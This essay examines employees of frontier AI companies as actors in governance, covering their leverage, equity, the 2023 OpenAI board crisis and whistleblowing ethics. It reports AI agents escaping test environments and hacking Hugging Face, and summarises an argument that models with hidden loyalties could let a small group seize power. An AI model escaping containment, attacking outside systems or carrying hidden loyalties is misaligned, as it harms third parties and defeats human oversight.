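# Employees of frontier AI companies as actors in AI governance

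## Who works at frontier AI companies, and why do they count in governance?

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use these models. Much of the writing about it concerns governments and company executives, but since at least 2020 some writers have counted employees as a separate party, with views and interests that can differ from management's. Employees build the models and run the safety tests, and they can quit, refuse a piece of work, or tell others what they have seen.

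At frontier AI companies, researchers devise training methods and run experiments, and engineers build the software and computing systems that training needs. Safety staff study how models fail and test them for dangerous abilities, security staff guard the models against theft and intrusion, and policy staff deal with governments and draft the company's own rules. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the registration statement (the "S-1") that the company filed before selling shares to the public. The figure for OpenAI is less certain. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relays a March 2026 Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that put the workforce at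 4,500; Reuters could not verify it. These totals include people in sales and administration, so fewer people train models or test them for danger. Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside a far larger company, so a letter from "Google employees" may carry the names of many people who have never worked on a frontier model.

Many others work on the models without being on the payroll. Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, describes AI as the product of a chain of engineers, contractors, cloud workers, data annotators (who label and rate the examples that models learn from), content moderators and vendors, spread over many firms. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (Andrias, 2026) points out that United States law obliges an employer to bargain only with its own employees. An annotator at a vendor therefore cannot compel the AI company to bargain. Annotators also tend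 to see separate tasks and not the finished model's test results, so they have less information, as well as less bargaining power, than the company's own employees.

A one-day strike at Google in November 2018 illustrates the gap between full-time employees and contractors. In *Activism by the AI Community*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2020) writes that 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment and misconduct. He writes that the strike helped to end forced arbitration, a contract term that keeps disputes out of court, for full-time workers. Contractors have some power (contracted Google workers in Pittsburgh voted to unionise in 2019), but when governance writers discuss the power of AI employees, they mostly mean staff researchers and engineers.

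### Three reasons to treat them as a separate actor

The first is knowledge. Andrias argues that staff can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can, and that they understand the systems better than the executives who deploy them. For example, Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), recounts how in summer 2026 roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After that became public, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had also got out and reached external networks during testing. Companies run these tests on their own systems, so outsiders learn of an escape from a victim, the company, or someone who works there.

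The company also needs their work. Anthropic listed failing to keep key staff among the business risks it disclosed to prospective investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is weak evidence on its own, since the report treats the risk as a mundane one. Anthropic's Claude models also wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which suggests that it may need staff less. For now, the need for staff gives them leverage, meaning the ability to change a company's decision by giving or withholding something it needs.

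Employees also count because their warnings can be credible to people who would discount the same words from an executive or a campaigner. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the companies were gambling with people's lives. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who was still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Phillips uses both statements to persuade readers on the political left, many of whom distrust the industry, that the danger is real.

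It does not carry weight with everyone. Phillips reports that many on the left regard such warnings as "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the firms that sell it. The socialist author Richard Seymour dismissed the September warnings as a public relations game that the industry had played for more than a decade. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat talk of existential risk as a scam. Coxon seems to have anticipated this charge in the remark about marketing. Resigning is a better answer, because the person who resigns gives up a salary and any shares not yet earned. But a sincere forecast of a 10% chance of extinction can still be wrong.

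### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplies the standard terms for what Coxon and Hubinger did. A member who objects to what an organisation does can leave (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people hold off from leaving. Hubinger used voice and stayed. Coxon used both exit and voice at once, which is common among AI researchers who quit over principle. Employees who leave can speak more freely, but they can no longer see what happens inside the company. Some AI workers were already leaving over such objections before the present boom. Belfield cites a small 2019 survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

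Voice includes internal escalation and whistleblowing. Internal escalation means taking a concern to people with more authority in the company, up to its board. Whistleblowing means that an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, so a report to the board can be both. Employees can judge many safety concerns against the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and for what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. An employee who sees colleagues skip a test can then cite the company's published commitment instead of relying on personal opinion.

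### The early analysis: Belfield in 2020

Belfield wrote before Anthropic existed, and his paper is now best read as history. He surveyed activism between 2013 and 2019 on autonomous weapons, on ethics and safety, and inside companies. 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, and in 2018 fifty signatories threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over suspected weapons work, which KAIST soon clarified it would not do. More than 8,000 people had signed a letter calling for safe and beneficial development. Staff had also organised within companies, most prominently at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Belfield concluded that the AI community was "an important autonomous actor" that analysts had to account for and other parties had to negotiate with.

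He offered two explanations for its successes. One was that AI researchers form an epistemic community: a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works, standards for judging claims, and a policy aim. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists played this part in the 1972 treaty that limited anti-missile defences. Such communities persuade best, on the account that Belfield borrowed from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, when

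- the issue is salient and uncertain,
- the experts have access to decision-makers,
- good data exist and the experts' aims fit existing institutional norms,
- the debate is still at an early or technical stage, and
- the experts are more credible and united than their rivals.

Belfield thought all five conditions broadly held, but expected the opportunity to shrink as the terms of debate became more fixed and the subject more political.

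His other explanation was bargaining power, which he defined as the ability to impose costs on the other side for not agreeing while avoiding or absorbing one's own. He found that four conditions favoured the employees: the companies' products needed constant upkeep and often depended on public goodwill, skilled replacements were hard to find, demand for talent exceeded supply, and staff were fairly committed to acting together. But the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

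In an appendix, he added the idea of a veto player, someone whose consent a change requires. He suggested that management and government had treated military AI as a two-player game and then discovered a third player. The term is useful because it describes a limited kind of power. A veto player can block a change but cannot introduce a new policy alone.

Belfield's analysis should be used with caution today. His "AI community" included professors, graduate students, campaigners and NGO workers, so some of its victories are weak evidence of what company employees can do. He also left open whether the community would stay cohesive as it grew, since newcomers would not all have attended the same small conferences. The kind of growth that worried him has since happened at Anthropic, whose staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months.

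### The case against giving them weight

If a few thousand unelected researchers and engineers can hold up a product, block a contract with an elected government or set the terms of public debate, they have power over matters that concern everyone, and voters cannot remove them. The digital rights group Fight for the Future made a similar complaint in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published on 14 September after the heads of several AI companies had called for a pause in development. The group accepts that the danger is real, but objects to industry leaders who think themselves best placed to write AI policy for humanity. It asks lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities most affected. It criticises "self-interested billionaires" rather than staff, but its reasoning also applies to employees to the extent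 that they share their leaders' interests and outlook.

Many employees share their company's financial interests. Holders of Anthropic options, including former staff, had $119 billion in paper gains on 30 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The report also cites two outside estimates, one that about 2,800 current and former employees each hold at least $1 million in vested shares, and another that 598 employees, excluding founders, each have at least $100 million. Both come from models that Reuters could not verify, and the filing does not show how the wealth is distributed. Staff may sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the annual results, so most of their holdings will stay tied to the company's value for some time. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any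 frontier company could bring sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. Employees who hold shares therefore have a financial reason not to call for such regulation.

They also share an outlook, partly through self-selection. Andrias writes that technology workers often choose the career because they believe technology can benefit society, and that they identify with their companies' stated missions. People who think nobody should build these systems at all are unlikely to take a job building them, and more likely to leave if they do. Employees' opinions may therefore vary widely for the industry but still cover only a narrow range of the public's views. That range hardly includes the views of people who live near data centres or of badly paid annotators in the Global South, whose grievances Phillips lists.

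Employees also differ in their concerns. Andrias finds some worried about military uses, others about jobs, and others about privacy, while Coxon fears extinction. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that early in 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter against the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The OpenAI signatories made up between 2 and 3% of the company's reported workforce of 4,500. The rest may have agreed but feared for their jobs, disagreed, or not cared. The letter doesn't show how many fell into each group, so it is risky to generalize about what employees want.

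Anthropic has a special class of shares that lets employees vote on certain matters. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that these votes are allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. This rewards generosity, but employees with more shares can pledge more and so gain more votes.

### Information and a check

Defenders of an employee role can accept nearly all of this and reply that employees have a more limited role than the objection assumes. Employees supply information and act as a check on management, while the public decides through its legislators and regulators. Employees do not need to be elected or representative to do that. If an engineer reports that a model left its test environment, or that managers released it before the tests were finished, an investigator can check the logs, so the engineer's salary and beliefs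 do not matter. Wealth and loyalty do bias what employees report, mostly by keeping them silent. That is a reason to infer little from an absence of complaints and to make complaining safer.

The reply works well for checkable facts but less well for forecasts like Hubinger's. With forecasts, listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement, and selection and shared culture matter a great deal. Lawmakers have good reason to hear both those forecasts and the independent experts Fight for the Future recommends.

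Refusal to work is harder to describe as information, because staff who try to stop a contract with a defence ministry are trying to change the outcome. One argument for refusing is that each employee only withholds their own labour, as any worker may, and that the company can still hire others or the government can buy elsewhere. This argument is weaker the harder the employees are to replace. A better argument is that the people who would otherwise decide are also unelected. Andrias argues that executives and investors should not make these decisions alone, and at Anthropic the seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A check on them by several thousand employees makes power somewhat less concentrated, even if it does not make it democratic.

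Some employees have themselves described their power as limited. In 2018 two Google workers circulated a letter against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that the company had kept secret. They wrote that individual employees organising against the latest dubious project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions". Lovely, who wants AI workers to use their power, expects them to influence whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but not to make those companies give up the goal of automating human work.

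## What gives these employees leverage, and how long will it last?

Employees can change a company's decision when refusing them would hurt the company more than giving in. Belfield's definition of bargaining power also requires that employees be able to withstand the harm a dispute does to them. In late 2026, senior technical staff at frontier AI companies are strong on both counts, but for reasons that could change quickly.

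These employees' leverage starts with their scarce skills, since few people have trained a frontier model. Meta offered some top researchers pay packages worth $300 million in 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. Andrias writes that engineers who build generative AI are costly to train as well as to hire. But very few people get offers like Meta's, and an average engineer has much less leverage than someone who knows how to keep a long training run from failing.

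Replacements also take time to become useful. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two anonymous employees at Google DeepMind's London office and Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned from it. They said that the company worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years, and that a new model may replace the old one before a new hire has learned to work on it. All three had taken part in a union drive there, so they have some reason to rate their leverage highly. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) also reports that frequent departures delay projects and unsettle the people who stay, but does not quantify the delay.

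Delay is expensive because the companies are racing one another, and a company that ships its next model a month late can lose customers to competitors that ship on time. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. thezvi treats this as a poor quarter and links it to a period when Anthropic's models were worse than competitors' in practical use.

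The same rivals make it easy for an employee to leave. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, Exame reports. In 2025 engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic eight times as often as the other way, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire cited in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Researchers choose employers for computing power, influence and mission as well as pay, and Anthropic told investors that drifting from its mission could undermine a culture it considers decisive to its success, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

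But companies survive the loss of individuals, even famous ones, so employees usually need to act together. American law makes this hard. Andrias writes that employers can delay recognising a union for months or years, and face almost no penalty for illegally firing organisers. Only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, according to Steinhorn.

### A worked example with invented numbers

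Every number in this example is made up. A company has 50 people preparing its next model, with 26 weeks of work left. Each week of delay costs $200 million in lost profit. A replacement costs $20 million to recruit and needs 26 weeks to become useful. When people leave, their colleagues can take on their work, up to 10% of the team's total, and anything beyond that waits until the replacements are ready.

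If one person leaves, colleagues cover the gap and the company pays $20 million for a replacement. If 20 people (40% of the team) leave together, colleagues cover 10% of the team's work and 30% goes undone. After 26 weeks the team is 0.3 × 26 = 7.8 weeks behind. The delay costs $1.56 billion and the replacements cost $400 million, so if management believes the threat, it should prefer meeting any demand that costs less than $1.96 billion. If the same 20 people leave five at a time, each group waiting until the previous group's replacements are ready, there is no delay and the company pays only the $400 million.

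If AI does half the team's work, the 20 people account for 20% of the work instead of 40%. The remaining staff and the AI cover 10% of the team's work, which leaves a delay of 2.6 weeks and a total cost of $920 million. If AI does three quarters of the work, the 20 people account for 10% and the delay disappears, so the employees lose their power over the schedule well before AI can do the whole job.

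This assumes that AI keeps working when people leave. If AI's half of the work has to wait for people to choose experiments and check results, the delay goes back to 7.8 weeks. Each week may also cost more, because research moves faster and competitors make more progress in a week. At $400 million a week, the walkout costs $3.52 billion, more than it would have cost without any AI.

| Invented case | Delay | Cost of delay | Cost of replacements | Total |
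|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person leaves | None | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| 20 leave, five at a time | None | $0 | $400m | $400m |
| 20 leave together | 7.8 weeks | $1,560m | $400m | $1,960m |
| 20 leave together; AI does half the work | 2.6 weeks | $520m | $400m | $920m |
| 20 leave together; AI does three quarters | None | $0 | $400m | $400m |
| 20 leave together; AI does half but waits for people | 7.8 weeks | $3,120m | $400m | $3,520m |

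### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The strongest real example of employees jointly threatening to leave is from OpenAI in November 2023, when staff used the threat to get their chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated after the board fired him. At the time, a non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Much of the detail comes from testimony in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached trial in spring 2026.

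The complaints about Altman came from senior staff. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified that he had gathered evidence of what he described as a pattern of deception, according to Quartz (2026). He spent about a year on it and produced a 52-page document. Helen Toner, another director, testified that documentation from Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, contributed to the board's decision to remove Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A third director, Tasha McCauley, testified that smaller interactions had given her "real doubt" about whether she could trust him, according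 to Courthouse News.

Up to this point, internal escalation had worked. Senior employees took their concerns to the directors, who had the power to remove Altman as chief executive and voted to do so on 16 November. The board announced the dismissal the next day, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave almost no detail. Altman testified that the directors told him little more than that. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city".

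The board made Murati interim chief executive and replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside the company. In that time she was in touch with Altman about his possible return while privately supporting his removal. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

On 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit as OpenAI's president in protest, would lead a new research unit at Microsoft. The same day, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Over 750 people eventually signed, roughly 97% of a workforce that press reports at the time put at about 770. The signers included Murati and Sutskever,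 who testified that he did not want the company "destroyed".

The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and press reports said Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Late on 21 November the board agreed to bring him back. All but one of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley resigned after his reinstatement.

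The crisis is good evidence that frontier AI employees can defeat a board within days, but not that they will use this power for safety or oversight, since here they overturned a decision by the board responsible for both. We can't tell from the signatures why each person signed. Some probably admired Altman, some wanted the share sale, and some feared the company would collapse. Refusing would also have been uncomfortable once most colleagues had signed.

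Sutskever, Murati and the directors had the documents containing the evidence against Altman, but they lacked the leverage of the 750 signatories, most of whom had to judge his dismissal from a short public statement. The signatories might have sided with the board if it had published its reasons, though the money involved might have led them to back Altman anyway. A board that expects to overrule a popular chief executive should at least prepare an explanation to give staff on the first day.

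Microsoft's job offers made the threat credible, and Microsoft made them because it wanted this team to keep building frontier models. Staff who threatened to leave unless their company slowed down would have a harder time finding a competitor to hire all of them on those terms. They might find investors instead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought commercial pressure was pushing safeguards aside, and they raised money for a new company that has since become one of the leaders in the race.

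### How shares hold people in place and set them free

In 2023 the pending share sale gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want their old company back. Shareholdings have since grown much larger. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, raising about $81 billion in the largest stock market listing ever. At that price its employees held about $232 billion in equity, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Each $1 change in the share price changes that average holding by about $530,000, so the fall from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close that day cut it by about $7.5 million on paper.

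Equity gives staff a reason to dislike a delayed release, and it also discourages them from leaving, because employees normally forfeit any equity that has not yet vested, or become fully theirs. About $73 billion of the paper gains on Anthropic's options had vested by the end of September 2026, and employees could earn the remaining $46 billion only by staying. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, said that Anthropic had very few departures because people knew what leaving would cost them (Antena 3, *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, relaying CNN).

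Money is probably only part of the explanation. SignalFire found in May 2025, before most of the rise in value, that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Exame reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that newer recruits come for the money and not the mission. If he is right, staff who joined before the boom are more likely than later recruits to put safety ahead of the share price.

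Experienced employees can also best afford to leave. Weinberg calculates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would hold about $66 million on average once they vest. The roughly 3,000 people hired in 2026 have much less. Benson estimated $10 million to $20 million each if Anthropic listed at $2 trillion, and Noahpinion notes in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* that its value soon settled about a fifth below that. Recent hires have also had less time to vest. The listing therefore mostly makes it easier for experienced employees to leave, and their departure would hurt Anthropic most. Newer employees still have a lot of money to gain by staying until their stock vests.

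Employees who have sold enough shares to live on can resign, refuse an assignment or speak publicly without worrying about losing their salary. But after two early chances to sell, most Anthropic employees must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The law requires at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. Someone who discovers a safety problem therefore cannot quickly sell and then speak. The delay may also make managers more willing to share business information with staff, since nobody can immediately trade on it.

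OpenAI has let its staff sell shares for cash without listing on a stock exchange. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. In August 2026 OpenAI completed another sale of about $7 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI bought these shares with its own money (Walter, 2026, *OpenAI-Aktie*), whereas outside investors had bought the shares in the two earlier rounds. A company that decides when such sales happen and who may take part has some leverage over employees who want to cash out. OpenAI also once used exit agreements that put former employees' vested equity at risk.

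Employees do not always sell their shares when they can. Anthropic's employees and other holders sold about $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026 at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK, although investors had reportedly been ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion. Some employees may have held back because they expected a better price after the listing, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 notes in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The listing price was more than three times as high. But by keeping their shares, these employees passed up some financial independence and stayed exposed to the share price.

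On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The same day, Jacob Coxon was outside his former employer's headquarters calling for a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Nobody knows how the thousands of employees between those two positions would react to a long and expensive delay, because they have not faced one since becoming rich.

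### If one company refuses, will another do the work?

Competition makes it easier for employees to resign, but it also limits what resigning or refusing can achieve, because a competitor may take on a project that staff force their company to drop. After staff protested against Project Maven, Google declined to renew the contract in 2019, and the data company Palantir took over the work. Lovely adds that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders refused a Pentagon deal that lacked guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google and several others later accepted terms that allowed "any lawful use".

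Lovely answers that competitors' employees also have leverage and may dislike the same work, and that a refusal sets an example for others. Both are plausible, but neither effect prevented the deals he describes. The second is also hard to test, since nobody can observe how many contracts companies would have signed without the earlier refusals.

Employees' leverage depends heavily on how good the competing models are. If a customer can get an almost equal model elsewhere, it loses little when one company refuses, so staff at that company can control what they themselves help to build but have much less control over whether it gets built. A customer that needs the best model may have to negotiate. Lovely notes that the government became more dependent on Anthropic after their dispute because of the hacking abilities of the company's unreleased Mythos model, and that both sides were reportedly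 seeking peace.

Executives use the same reasoning about the pace of development. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Employees who want one company to slow down have to overcome that argument as well as the cost. They could answer the argument better by acting at several companies at once, which is why some proposals have staff pledge to act only if enough people elsewhere do the same.

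### Automated research

Lovely argues that AI researchers are working to remove their own leverage. They are now harder to replace than any other workers in the industry, but once AI systems can do all of AI research and development, a company can buy more computer chips instead of keeping them. He writes that they would lose their leverage first, and everyone else would lose theirs afterwards. In May 2026 he reported growing talk that full automation could arrive that year, but he expected it to take longer. The employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to organise before their company can claim that AI has made them replaceable. Exame reports that some researchers are hurrying to secure their finances for the same reason.

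Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more serious consequence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do those people's work would make their cooperation unnecessary. A company's leaders could then direct a very large AI workforce that obeys them personally, or build hidden loyalties into models that governments and armies later adopt. With few humans left in the research process, few would be in a position to notice or object. On this view, the loss of employee leverage removes one check on a small group taking control.

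The argument is sound if AI can replace nearly all the staff who matter, including those who would notice a hidden loyalty. The companies' figures show rapid progress toward that point, but not that it is near. Besides Claude's large share of code contributions, Anthropic reported that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint. But code volume is a weak measure of research, because an engineer can approve a lot of generated code without getting better at deciding which experiment to run. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to advertise its productivity.

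Anthropic published a more relevant measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The estimate also covers only one company over six months. Even if AI fully replaced people in 26% of the work in the invented example, the walkout of 20 people would still delay the model by about five weeks, down from 7.8.

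Hiring, however, suggests that AI is not yet a good substitute for senior researchers. Anthropic kept hiring rapidly while Claude was taking over the writing of code, and in mid-2026 OpenAI rehired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, to work on AI that improves itself. This fits better with the last case in the table, where AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also states that AI cannot yet fully improve itself, though Anthropic has warned that this ability could come sooner than people are ready for.

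Employees' leverage may therefore keep rising for a while, then fall abruptly once AI can also choose the experiments and judge the results, which is a goal of Anthropic's business plan. Nobody can predict from the published figures when this will happen, but staff who intend to use their leverage should not assume they have a decade.

Employees' knowledge could stay useful for longer than their labour. Someone who only supervises AI systems doing research can still report a skipped test, as long as they have access to the work and it does not move too fast to follow. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might develop so quickly that it would not have time to evaluate and safeguard them. A small group of supervisors would find it easier to act together than 5,000 employees do, and each would be harder to spare. But their employer could also choose them more carefully.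 Amodei told investors in November that Anthropic had been "very disciplined" about turning away talented people who did not fit its culture, and a company that needs only a few dozen people can be even stricter.

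## What do employees owe their company and the public?

Employees may have leverage that it would be wrong to use. People who work at frontier AI companies have promised to serve their employer and keep its secrets. They also have a duty to the public, because they help build systems that could harm people who never agreed to the risk. These duties are usually compatible, since companies also want safe products. They conflict when managers want to go ahead with something an employee thinks is dangerous.

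Loyalty requires an employee to work carefully, avoid conflicts of interest and protect the company's property and reputation. A loyal employee can still raise concerns inside the company, since managers can't fix problems they don't know about. According to Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, some scholars worry that whistleblowing is disloyal by definition, while others question this. Even if whistleblowing is disloyal, it may be right, because a promise to serve an employer cannot oblige anyone to help with a serious wrong.

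Confidentiality is a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter on professional ethics, allows professionals to break a confidence if the threatened harm is major, clear, close to certain, and too imminent for another solution. An engineer who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would fail this test. But the chapter is mainly about clients' personal secrets, and it gives organisations a weaker right to secrecy than individuals, so a company's release plans deserve less protection than a patient's diagnosis.

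The same chapter uses a legal case to show how hard it is to act on a prediction. In 1969 a therapist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the police that a patient had threatened to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The police questioned the patient and let him go, and he later murdered her. California's courts ruled that therapists have a duty to protect the public from dangerous patients, and therapists objected that they can seldom predict what a patient will do. AI engineers have even less evidence for their predictions, since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind they fear.

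Employees also owe their colleagues honesty. A safety tester should report results accurately even if exaggerating them might stop a bad release, because colleagues need to trust the next report. It is also better to refuse a task openly than to do it badly on purpose, because other people may unknowingly build on the faulty work. Colleagues can also expect some privacy. After Jacob Coxon resigned, messages about him from a group chat of Anthropic staff appeared in a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. Whoever passed them on may have had the writers' permission, but if not, they exposed colleagues to a risk those colleagues had not chosen.

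Refusing to take part in a serious wrong is easier to justify than disclosing it, because disclosure breaks a promise and can harm people who did nothing wrong. An employee who declines a task reveals no secrets and leaves the company free to assign someone else. The company may still dismiss the employee for refusing, so some staff have campaigned for a contractual right to refuse.

### De George: preventing serious harm

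Richard De George, an American business ethicist, proposed the best-known test for going public in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end crash. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. De George considers it permissible for engineers and other workers in large corporations to go public about a product's safety if

- the product will do serious and considerable harm,
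- they have told their superiors about their concerns, and
- they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

He considers it obligatory only if, in addition,

- they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong, and
- there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

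The internal steps give the company a chance to fix the problem or explain why the employee is mistaken. A mistaken accusation also does damage, as TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* points out. De George sets a higher bar for an obligation to blow the whistle because whistleblowers often lose a great deal. He warned against a myth of the engineer as a moral hero, and did not think engineers had to ruin their careers for a disclosure that would probably achieve nothing.

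De George wrote about products such as cars, but his test also covers harm to people who never use the product. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* gives a version in which the harm may fall on an innocent bystander or the general public. That suits AI, since an attack planned with a model's help could kill people who never used the model.

### Davis: avoiding complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thought that this theory did not fit the people it was supposed to describe. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, calls it the standard theory and sets out three mismatches with what we know about whistleblowers:

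- They often pay a heavy price, although the theory starts from an ordinary duty to prevent harm when the cost is modest.
- Some of them reveal wrongs that threaten no further harm.
- They usually fail to prevent the harm they reveal.

His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against launching in January 1986, but managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. He then testified to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. His testimony came too late to save the crew, but if he had kept quiet, he would have helped his company give the commission a false account.

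Davis therefore grounds the duty in the employee's own part in the wrong. As Oxford University Press quotes him, the obligation should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his theory, you must reveal what you know to the public, or to someone who suitably represents it, when

- you learned it through your work for an organisation that you joined voluntarily,
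- you believe that this organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing,
- you believe that your work will contribute to the wrong unless you speak, and
- both beliefs are justified and true.

Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis has misread both the theory and cases such as Challenger and the Pinto. For example, an honest account of a disaster may prevent the next one, so Boisjoly's testimony could count as preventing harm. The two theories still give different reasons for speaking. In De George's, the engineer is like a passer-by who can stop an accident, and may stay silent if speaking would not help. In Davis's, the engineer has helped to cause the problem and has to stop contributing to it, even if the company carries on.

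### A lawful release with a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose an engineer thinks that releasing a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. The release is legal. The company has run every test in its safety framework and published the results. Managers and the board have heard the engineer out but put the chance at 1 in a million.

De George's test is about harm that a product "will" do, but even the engineer is 99.9% sure that there will be no pandemic. It seems wrong to ignore the risk for that reason, so we might count expected deaths instead. The engineer's estimate implies 1,000 expected deaths and the board's implies one. Whether the harm is serious then depends on whose estimate we use, and nobody can measure the probability.

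Going public is permissible on the engineer's own figures, but it is probably not obligatory. Documents might convince an impartial observer that the model gave dangerous answers in a test, but they are unlikely to show that the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million. The engineer also lacks strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm, because a competitor may release a similar model a month later.

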